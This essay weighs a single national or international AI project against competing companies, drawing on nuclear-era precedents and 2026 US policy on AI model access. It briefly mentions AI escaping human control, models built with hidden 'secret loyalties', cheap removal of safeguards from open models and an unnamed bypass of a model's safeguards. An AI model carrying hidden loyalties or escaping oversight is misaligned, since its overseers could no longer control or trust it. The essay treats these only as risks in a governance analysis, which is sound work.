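Forethought's Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson examined what would change if one Western AI project replaced several. They tentatively conclude that centralization would be harmful, but they are most confident that nobody should be sure of the answer.

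Companies that fear losing to a competitor have a reason to neglect safety, and a single project would have no Western competitor. But Hadshar and Davidson expect only a modest improvement, since teams inside the project might still race each other, and regulation could restrain several companies without merging them. Competition can also reward caution, because companies look for faults in each other's systems, publish safety research to appear responsible, and sell safer products to customers who can tell the difference.

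The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. If the United States pooled its computing power, it might move faster and gain a larger lead. That lead would let it slow down between human-level AI and systems far beyond it, when Hadshar and Davidson think safety work would be most valuable. But China might pool its own resources in response. Bureaucracy and the loss of competing ideas could slow the American project. A government that had justified the project as a race against China would also find it politically harder to pause, even with a comfortable lead.

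A single project would have fewer security systems for a thief to break into, and it could use the government's best protection. It would also be a more valuable target, so foreign governments would probably attack it sooner and with more effort. If it grew very large, it might have more employees and buildings to protect than several smaller projects combined. Hadshar and Davidson therefore think centralization would protect model weights better against weaker thieves than against China.

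Their deciding concern is that a single project would concentrate power. Rival companies have the expertise to recognize each other's misconduct and a motive to expose it. They also have to sell their best systems to keep up, which gives the public access, whereas a single project could keep its best systems for itself. It would probably work closely with the White House, leaving fewer independent centers of power. In the worst case, a small group could use the project to seize permanent control of the country. The group might build models with secret loyalties, and few outside experts would be able to find them.

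Congress could try to prevent this by letting many companies adapt the project's models and sell access to them, or by forbidding the project to lobby or buy media companies. Hadshar and Davidson doubt that such rules would last, because officials can reverse a policy, whereas a company facing competitors has to keep selling to survive. They have seen no plan that explains what would make a project obey its checks once it became enormously powerful.

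They also reject the claim that centralization is bound to happen. Expensive training reduces the number of companies that can compete, but not necessarily to one. Suppose AGI earns revenue *R* and costs *C* to train. Two projects that split the revenue equally both cover their costs if

R/2 > C,

so a second company has a reason to enter whenever revenue is more than twice the cost. A leading company might still pull far ahead by using AI to do its research. To limit its lead, the government could make it sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power of its best one.

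Hadshar and Davidson list several ways they could be wrong. Perhaps only a single project can be made secure, or regulation will fail to restrain several companies. China might lack the chips to speed up. Their conclusion also depends on how they compare the risks. They put the chance of catastrophe from AI systems that escape human control below 10 percent, lower than many people in the field do. Someone who thinks that danger is much greater might accept more concentrated power to reduce it.

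### The argument for one project

Supporters of a single project can argue that competition discourages AI companies from stopping. Ackerman cites Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic saying that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives," and Evan Hubinger, who still works there and puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent. People who believe this and keep building AI may reason that a less careful rival would otherwise build it first. Each company can make that argument about the others, so none has a good reason to stop alone. A single project could delay a model for six months without losing customers or investors to a domestic competitor.

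Regulators could try to produce the same result with several companies, but they would have to understand each company's unreleased systems and write rules for a technology that changes within months. A single project's managers would see test results as they came in and could assign the best safety researchers to the most dangerous model instead of leaving them divided among companies.

Security is an equally serious argument for a single project. If three companies have models of similar ability, a thief needs to steal from only the least secure one. Each additional company also gives the government another set of employees, suppliers and networks to check. A single project could keep its model weights at a few guarded sites and restrict access to them, which would be very difficult for a company that serves millions of customers.

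Supporters also respond to concerns about concentration of power by arguing that private companies have already concentrated it. Gibbons compares the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic to the president, who alone can order a nuclear attack. Each executive can decide to release a model that other people might use to harm millions, though releasing it is not itself an attack. Nobody elected these executives, and in a poll reported in Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026), 74 percent of Americans said they did not trust the leaders of AI companies. Congress could cut a public project's budget and question its director under oath, and voters could replace the president who appointed the director. If one or two companies are going to dominate anyway, a public monopoly may be the only kind that voters can influence.

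Both sides want to prevent a small group from gaining unchecked power. They disagree about whether competition or public law is more likely to prevent it, and the nuclear cases offer evidence about public law.

### Theft and racing in the nuclear record

Putting American bomb work in one project did not stop the theft of secrets. At least four Soviet spies worked at Los Alamos despite compartmentalization. Concentrating weapon design at one laboratory may have helped them, because a single well-placed scientist could learn about the most important work. But the United States never ran several bomb projects at once, so nobody can say whether separate projects would have leaked more.

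Theft would probably do more damage with AI than it did with nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union still had to obtain uranium and build reactors before it could use stolen designs. Someone who stole a model's weights would need only the computers to run it. This strengthens the case for protecting weights but gives no reason to expect that a single project would succeed in protecting them.

The Manhattan Project eliminated commercial racing. The army paid its contractors' costs, and no American company was trying to beat another to a bomb. But the lack of domestic competitors did not make the project's leaders cautious, because they were thinking about Germany. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022), German leaders decided against an all-out effort in June 1942 because they expected a bomb to take three or four years and needed the workers and materials elsewhere. The Americans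 were racing a country that had largely dropped out, and they kept going after Germany surrendered. This history fits Hadshar and Davidson's worry about pausing well.

The prediction that centralization would provoke a rival has less support. Stalin began his crash program after the United States destroyed Hiroshima. He would probably have done the same if three American organizations had built the bomb instead of one.

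### Legal checks and oversight

The AEC's history suggests that a government can get around a legal check without breaking the law. Congress gave the commission custody of the bombs in 1946 but let the president transfer them to the military, which held 90 percent of them by 1961. A future AI law could have the same weakness if it banned military use of a project's models but let the president make exceptions in an emergency. Anyone judging such a law would need to look at who could grant exceptions and how long those exceptions could last.

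Other checks on the AEC did work. Congress ended its monopoly on reactors in 1954 and abolished it twenty years later, and a court forced it to comply with environmental law in 1971. A powerful public monopoly need not be permanent. But these successes mostly concerned civilian reactors, where opponents could obtain the facts and argue in public. Sheep ranchers in Utah had much less success against the AEC over fallout, because the commission controlled the evidence. Supporters of a single AI project want it to be secure and promise that it would be under public control. But keeping its work secret enough to prevent theft would put its critics in much the same position as the ranchers, which would make public control harder to exercise.

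The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy is a mixed precedent for Slotkin. It had expert staff and a legal right to information, which few members of Congress have on AI. It also pressed for more weapons and became an ally of the nuclear industry. Because all atomic legislation went to the committee, members of Congress who distrusted it had nowhere else to take a bill. A joint committee on AI could avoid some of these problems if other committees kept the power to hold hearings and propose laws. It would also need a law requiring private companies to give it information, because the committee in 1946 oversaw a government agency rather than private companies.

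Sunstein's commission would regulate AI without having to promote it, so it would not have the AEC's conflicting duties. Government shares in AI companies would bring that conflict back. If the Treasury owned half of a company, it would make money from every product that the government's own regulators approved and lose money whenever a safety rule delayed a release.

A new commission would probably be less independent than the AEC was. The president could not dismiss an AEC commissioner over policy, but Sunstein thinks recent Supreme Court decisions make it unlikely that Congress could protect AI commissioners in the same way. He suggests that the president could publicly promise to respect such a limit, though nobody could enforce the promise. The new commission might therefore answer to the president on every important decision, which would make it a weaker defense against the danger Hadshar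 and Davidson fear most.

### Thierer's objection to government control

Adam Thierer rejects public ownership of AI companies, whether whole or partial, in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The R Street Institute, a think tank that favors free markets, published the paper. Thierer argues that companies discover what works by trying different ideas and letting customers choose. Under public ownership, he says, officials would have to decide which companies to support and which technical approaches to develop. He also sees a threat to free speech, since the government would have power over systems that people use to communicate and find information. He would address AI's harms through taxes and regulations that apply to everyone.

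The nuclear record partly supports the argument that public ownership holds back private industry, since the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 left companies little reason to develop their own reactors. But when Congress opened the field in 1954, companies hesitated until the government offered subsidies and limited their liability. Government laboratories had done most of the early work, so it is hard to argue that public ownership had held back an industry that was ready to take over.

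Thierer's point about innovation is stronger for AI, because a competitive industry already exists and a government that absorbed it would end experiments now under way. His argument is less effective against people who want to slow AI down, because faster discovery is part of the problem if the most capable models are as dangerous as Coxon and Hubinger fear. Ordinary regulation might be enough, depending on how well it works. Hadshar and Davidson include that among the points on which they could be wrong.

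### How AI differs from the bomb

There was no atomic industry in 1942, so the army did not have to take one away from anyone. AI, however, came out of private companies. In *Against historic normalization* (2026), the historian Adam Tooze argues that "political economy" separates the present from the Manhattan Project. In the full version, a Financial Times column that Al Bayan published in Arabic, he describes the Manhattan Project as a model of state industrial policy run by experts. AI instead grew out of the technology and business of search engines and advertising. Technology companies first funded it with their own cash and then turned to Wall Street.

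Stopping would therefore be expensive for people outside the project. Tooze repeats a colleague's remark that winding down the Manhattan Project would not have crashed the stock market. A government that seized or paused the AI companies would have to deal with their investors, their lenders, and the pension funds that hold their shares. It might keep a dangerous program going for that reason, even under public ownership.

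AI companies also sell their product to the public. Gibbons quotes two writers who find nothing in the nuclear world comparable to releasing "a generally usable, improvable, and potentially transformative capability." No American lost a useful tool when the army kept the bomb secret, but a single AI project that kept its best models to itself would deprive hospitals, businesses and researchers of them. However, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) warns that once a company publishes a model openly, very little can stop it from spreading, and users can cheaply remove its safeguards with further training. A single authority could prevent such releases at home, but it could not recall models that people had already downloaded.

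The AEC enforced its monopoly largely by owning all the fissile material in the country. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues that AI has no equally scarce ingredient and that computing power is the closest thing to one. Chips have many ordinary uses, so an AI authority could not simply take ownership of them all. It would have to distinguish the data centers that train the most advanced models from the rest, and keep doing so as more efficient methods let smaller data centers train comparable models.

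The largest difference between AI and the bomb is that an AI model can do work for its owner. It can help to develop its successor, write software, analyze intelligence and handle administration. The Manhattan Project depended on a huge workforce, and some of its scientists signed petitions, broke the rules or quit. An AI project that gave much of its work to models would need fewer people, so fewer people could refuse an order or tell Congress about it.

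The United States also found its nuclear monopoly hard to turn into political power, since using it meant threatening a war. A monopoly on highly capable AI could be useful every day, in business, research, policing and elections, without threatening anyone. The nuclear cases therefore probably understate how much power a single AI authority would have. They also make a monopoly look easier to dismantle than an AI monopoly would be, because the AEC could not use its bombs to influence the votes in Congress that ended it.

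### How far Washington went in 2026

The federal government has tried to control what private companies do with their AI models without creating a national AI project. In February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to loosen contract terms that barred using them for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. According to R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco*, the Pentagon also labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label it had never before given an American company. During the dispute, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act.

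On June 2 Trump set up a voluntary system in which developers can give the government up to 30 days to review a model before its release. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) notes that his order expressly did not create a licensing requirement. Ten days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) explains that Anthropic cut off everyone because it could not check the nationality of all its users.

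The government said it had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. According to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*, Anthropic replied that the flaw was narrow and no worse than those in models already on sale. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that Commerce allowed selected organizations to use Mythos 5 on June 26 and lifted the remaining restrictions on both models less than three weeks after the original order.

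When the Commerce Department shut down two commercial products with a letter, it was the first time the government had used export controls to restrict access to an AI model, according to Lawfare. The Center for American Progress calls the result "an emerging system of de facto licensing." No law set a clear standard for when the department could do this. The Atomic Energy Commission had far broader licensing powers, but Congress had debated them for ten months and specified who could use them and when. Anthropic complied with the letter within a day, which weakens the claim that the government must own AI companies to control them.

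Congress has considered narrower measures. In August Representatives Celeste Maloy and Sara Jacobs proposed the ATOMIC Act, under which the Energy Department's laboratories would test large developers' models for nuclear risks. According to KSL's *Can we keep AI from risking national security?* (2026), the bill's definition of an "AI nuclear incident" includes a model's production of Restricted Data. Under the rule Congress wrote in 1946, a new fact about bomb design could be secret as soon as a chatbot generated it.

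## What the international precedents say about a world AI authority

A national AI project would leave other countries free to build their own. Several groups have therefore proposed international arrangements, which face many of the problems that American and Soviet officials argued over in 1946.

### Lessons from 1944–1951

Zaidi and Dafoe studied the early attempts at international control of nuclear technology to learn how governments might handle a powerful new technology. Their most hopeful lesson is that proposals that would normally seem naive can become official policy, most likely when a technology is spectacularly disruptive and people feel that ordinary international politics has failed. Officials who thought mainly about national power also supported international control for a time, but their support was shallow. Baruch's team gave up once the Soviet Union refused their terms.

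Policymakers mostly improvised, and the atomic scientists spent more energy on the domestic bill than on examining the plans for international control. Much of the public believed that the bomb depended on a single "atomic secret", even though scientists repeatedly explained that it did not. Some people proposed violence, including the military analyst George Eliot, who in 1949 wanted to make Moscow choose between accepting the Baruch Plan and having its atomic plants bombed.

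Zaidi and Dafoe treat the whole episode as a single case and caution that they know much less about Soviet decisions than about American ones. They also list several ways in which AI differs from the bomb. Private companies play a leading role in AI, its accident risks are harder to picture, and no event comparable to Hiroshima has shown its danger. A country that can retaliate after a nuclear attack also gains little from more bombs, whereas there is no obvious point at which more capable AI stops being useful.

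Some of the other differences they saw between AI and nuclear technology have become less convincing since 2021. They described AI as more public, but the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, describes companies racing in secrecy. They thought newcomers could enter AI more easily, which is no longer true of the most advanced models. Forethought projects that the largest training run will cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. They also thought today's great powers were in less direct conflict than the United States and the Soviet Union had been, but that looks weaker now that Washington restricts China's access to chips.

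Governments no longer see the danger as far-fetched, either. In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026) welcomed world leaders' calls at the United Nations to rein in the race to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), but asked for practical solutions.

### The main proposals

Forethought's 2026 series proposes a joint project to build AGI, modeled on the satellite consortium Intelsat. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States could have built a global satellite system alone, but it chose to work with partners to win over developing countries in its contest with the Soviet Union. In 1964 it founded Intelsat with European nations, Canada, Japan and Australia.

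Votes in Intelsat depended on expected use of the system, which gave the United States 60.1 percent. Important decisions needed another 12.5 percent, so the Americans had to win some European votes. They got these favorable terms quickly by promising to renegotiate later. They kept the promise, and the agreements that took effect in 1973 capped their share at 40 percent. Intelsat covered every continent by 1969 and had a near-monopoly on international satellite communications for more than a decade. Competitors then weakened it, and its members privatized it in 2001.

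The AGI version would have nine founders: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would hire one or more companies to build AGI and would ban training of the most advanced models outside the project. China could join later. Countries that stayed out but did not train such models would receive a share of the profits, access to the project's AI, and a promise that it would not be used to violate their sovereignty. Countries that refused these terms would lose all AI-related trade.

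Intelsat shows that the United States can share control of a valuable technology with its allies. It offers little evidence about sharing control with rivals, because the Soviet Union stayed out and launched its own small system. The record is mixed even among allies, since Congress ended atomic cooperation with Britain in 1946, less than a year after Truman had signed a memorandum promising it.

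Countries outside the two leading powers might instead work together. *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025) proposes a project for these "bridge powers" and reports that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China.

Others look to the IAEA, which inspects nuclear work but does not own it. Robinson and Üzümcü argue in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026) that governments have managed global risks before, including nuclear weapons, and must now do so for AI. Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, told Lenta.ru in October 2026 that an AI counterpart to the IAEA was unlikely because the technology's spread would be hard to control.

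The AI Futures Project's "Plan A" rejects a single project. In its scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to delay superintelligence until 2040. They make AI research public and let dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders. The forecasters present the deal as a recommendation rather than a prediction.

| Proposal | Who would build advanced AI | Closest precedent |
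|---|---|---|
| Forethought's joint project | Companies hired by a coalition of democracies | The Atomic Development Authority, but without the main rival as a founder |
| Bridge-power project | A group of countries outside the United States and China | Britain's separate bomb program |
| An AI counterpart to the IAEA | Companies and governments, under inspection | The IAEA of 1957 |
| Plan A | Dozens of companies, under rules set mainly by two governments | Bohr's call for an open world |

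### Chips as a counterpart to uranium

The Acheson–Lilienthal consultants could build their plan around uranium because every bomb program needed it. Advanced chips are the nearest equivalent in AI. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calls them the "fundamental substrate" of AI development. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief by scientific advisers, suggests that governments could control where chips go or change their design.

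Chips are easier to control than uranium in one respect. Prospectors kept finding new ore, but only a few companies design the best AI chips and only a few factories can make them. *Introducing Plan A*, by a writer who contributed to the plan, explains how the United States and China could jointly supervise the factories, trace existing chips through sales records, and move them to data centers that both could inspect. The AI Futures Project estimates that the two countries could find 98.5 percent of existing chips.

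Unlike uranium, however, a chip becomes more useful as people find better ways to train AI. Suppose a government hides a fraction *h* of its chips, and improved methods double what each chip can accomplish every *T* years. The hidden chips could do as much as its whole original stock after

t = T · log₂(1/h).

If *h* is 1.5 percent, that takes about six doublings, or six years if each doubling takes one year and twelve if each takes two. The AI Futures Project thinks a hidden program would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Either way, controlling chips provides only limited time. Once someone can train a dangerous model on an ordinary university's equipment, inspectors will have no practical way to find every violator.

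### Dangerous and safe AI work

The consultants of 1946 counted work as dangerous even if it would need minor changes before it could be used to make a bomb. Forethought's candidate for the most dangerous activity in AI is automating AI research, because a model that can do it might rapidly produce much stronger successors. Under its draft treaty, members would need approval to train any model with more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations, and would have to let the project check that the model could not do a meaningful share of AI research. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) suggests restricting only such capabilities while encouraging others, such as forecasting, but leaves open whether this is technically possible.

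Dangerous AI work may not be separable from safe work, because a model that writes software and solves mathematical problems well has most of the skills that AI research needs. By the standard of 1946, many ordinary commercial models would count as dangerous.

The consultants hoped to make power reactors safe by denaturing their fuel, but Zaidi and Dafoe note that this proved technically impossible. The closest equivalent in AI is training a model to refuse dangerous requests. Since users can undo that training in a published model, a treaty that treated such models as safe could repeat the consultants' mistake.

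Military uses are even harder to separate. Governments have found it easiest to limit weapons that look different from civilian goods, or that inspectors can examine without learning much else. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 needed no inspectors, because spies could recognize a warship under construction by its guns and armor. Nuclear plants look much the same whether they serve power stations or bombs, but they are separate from the rest of a country's economy and armed forces. In 1967 West German officials worried that IAEA inspectors would steal industrial secrets, but not that they would expose the country's other defenses.

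Anti-satellite weapons had both problems. Many spacecraft could double as weapons, and Soviet negotiators in the late 1970s wanted the American Space Shuttle included in a ban. American officials would not accept the inspections needed to tell weapons from other spacecraft, because these could have exposed other military secrets. The talks failed. AI is likely to have both problems too, since armies and companies use similar software for many purposes.

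This is strong evidence against a treaty on AI in weapons but weaker evidence against limits on training, because inspectors can count the chips in a large data center without examining the software in every drone. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report, similarly describes workable ways to check some AI agreements but predicts severe political difficulty with mobile devices such as weapons.

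### Seeing a violation early

If governments had to register every large data center, an unregistered one would be illegal even if it only ran an online shop. Its existence would be a warning sign, or "red light", like a uranium mine outside the Authority in the 1946 plan.

Inspectors would still have to search for hidden data centers and check that registered ones were doing only what their owners claimed. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) describes how IAEA inspectors already do something similar with the nuclear material that countries declare. AI inspectors could start almost at once by counting chips and installing cameras, if governments let them in. Devices built into the chips might later report the chips' location, reducing the need for visits.

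The second job is harder than it was in 1946, because a data center can switch from permitted to forbidden work without any visible change. Warning times could also be much shorter. A government that seized one of the Authority's plants would still have had to make bombs, but one that seized a data center holding a finished model could use the model immediately.

Inspectors who saw enough to rule out cheating might also learn enough to help an enemy. Zaidi and Dafoe think this problem was especially severe in 1946 because Stalin regarded foreign access to Soviet territory as a fundamental risk. Plan A would reduce the problem by leaving fewer secrets to protect. *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* describes an option called "total research transparency", which would make nearly all algorithms, code and documentation public but keep model weights and much of the training data inside the data centers.

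Anyone with hidden chips could use openly published research to train models more efficiently, which would shorten *T* in the formula above. The plan would still keep research open because openness would also help safety researchers and expose dangerous practices. This makes sense only if inspectors have found nearly all the chips.

### Spreading the data centers

Forethought's project would be much less balanced than the 1946 plan, which would have spread similar plants among several countries. Half of its computing power would be in the United States, and the other eight founders would share the rest, averaging about 6 percent each. To make up for this, the leaders of every founding country would have access to "kill switches" that could disable the data centers. The project would also encrypt its model weights and divide them among the founders, so that using them would require the consent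 of two-thirds of the founders. Any four of the nine could therefore block their use. This protection would fail if someone had already made an unencrypted copy.

Forethought concedes that the United States might reject the kill switches. It suggests that each founder could instead own some of the chips and have the power to destroy only those.

Plan A relies on a similar threat, which it calls "mutually assured compute destruction". If the deal collapsed, each side could use kill switches to destroy chips the other had added since the deal began (*AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*). The 1946 plan offered only a fair start in the next arms race, whereas Plan A tries to return both countries to roughly where they were before the deal.

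Destroying chips would not erase what researchers had learned, or models that someone had copied elsewhere. Each government would also have to trust that its rival would not use the switches during an unrelated crisis, such as a war over Taiwan. But either government could act without waiting for a Security Council vote, the weakness that Baruch tried and failed to remove.

### Who would check the authority

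The Acheson–Lilienthal consultants could safely be vague about who would control the Authority, because it would have had no army. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) explains why an AI authority might be much harder to restrain. Whoever builds AGI has to decide whose instructions it follows, and the obvious answer is the project's own board. If AGI then improved itself very quickly, the project might soon control an economy and military technology that nobody else could match. It could decide whether to share power, and would in practice be a world government. Forethought thinks nobody can rule this out, though it depends on how fast AI improves, how long the improvement lasts, and whether the project still needs outsiders such as chip suppliers.

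A private company is the least likely to become too powerful for outsiders to stop, because its own government could take it over. A national project would have no government above it, but other countries could threaten war or withhold chip-making equipment. An international project that included the main chip-making countries would be the hardest to stop from outside. Forethought still prefers an international project, because its members could resist any government that tried to take control. The case for it therefore depends on whether these internal checks are strong enough to make up for the weaker outside ones.

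Under the voting rules, the United States would have 52 percent of the votes, enough to win ordinary decisions alone. Major decisions, such as when to release a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and two-thirds of the founders. To pass one, the United States would need the support of at least five of the other eight founders and almost 15 percentage points more of the vote. But the other members would have only 48 percent of the votes, so they could never pass a major decision without American support. Enforcing the treaty is a major decision, so the United States could block any penalty for its own violations, as the permanent members of the Security Council could in 1946.

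Most of the world would have little say in the project. Forethought points to a survey of 24 countries in which 64 percent of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern their country, compared with 31 percent in the countries most likely to join. It also argues that going from one ruler to a hundred million voters matters far more than going from a hundred million to eight billion. The argument may be right about the danger of dictatorship, but it gives the excluded countries no reason to trust the project. In a footnote to Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, the author admits that the design underrepresents most of humanity and says he has become more hesitant about such a project. He now thinks AI's self-improvement may be less dramatic, and that ordinary commercial incentives may be enough to make AI safe.

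Plan A avoids giving one organization this much power by keeping many companies at a similar level. But the United States and China would still control the chip supply and set the pace of research, and other countries would have less than a full vote. In the discussion of *AI 2040 is it actually a deal*, one of the plan's authors called its international governance "relatively structureless" and invited critics to suggest something better. Around 2040, the plan would also give AI systems the final say over matters such as launching nuclear weapons if people were very certain the systems were safe, so the plan's safety would depend on that judgment being correct.

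### Two readings of 1946

The failure of the Baruch Plan can support opposite conclusions about AI. One is that rivals will never hand a decisive technology to a common authority. Zaidi and Dafoe come close to this view when discussing the 1946 talks. They think clearer and better-informed policymaking would probably not have saved the talks, and that success would have required much larger changes, such as Stalin dying in 1945 and a more accommodating leader replacing him, fewer conflicts over Europe and Asia, or equal military power between the two sides.

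The other reading is that the United States offered poor terms too late. In July 1946 Commerce Secretary Henry Wallace complained to Truman that the Soviet Union had only two things to bargain with: American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium. He objected that the United States was asking the Soviets to reveal both before it decided whether to continue negotiating. Bohr had wanted to approach Moscow before the bomb existed, when neither side had anything to give up.

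The first reading fits the evidence about Stalin better, since he had begun a crash program before anyone made him an offer. The second is more useful for AI, because negotiators can still change the terms and the timing. Under Plan A, for instance, both countries would open their data centers at the same time, so neither would have to reveal what it has before the other does.

*Introducing Plan A* also suggests that China would welcome an enforced tie because it is behind. The Soviet Union was behind too, and Stalin preferred to catch up. AI might be different because it could endanger the country that builds it. Stalin does not seem to have feared the bomb or an arms race, and a bomb under Soviet control was no threat to him. If Chinese and American leaders believed that superintelligence could escape its makers' control, each would have a reason to stop even if it expected to win. Otherwise,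 their bargaining will probably closely resemble that of 1946.

Governments might also have very little time. Agreements lapse, as the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals did in 2026, and a deal on chips becomes harder to enforce every year. Forethought has also proposed an international convention that would begin when AI crossed a set threshold. The United States would pause its most advanced work for one month while governments drafted treaties. In 1946 the UN Atomic Energy Commission needed more than six months to agree on a recommendation, and the Soviet Union abstained.
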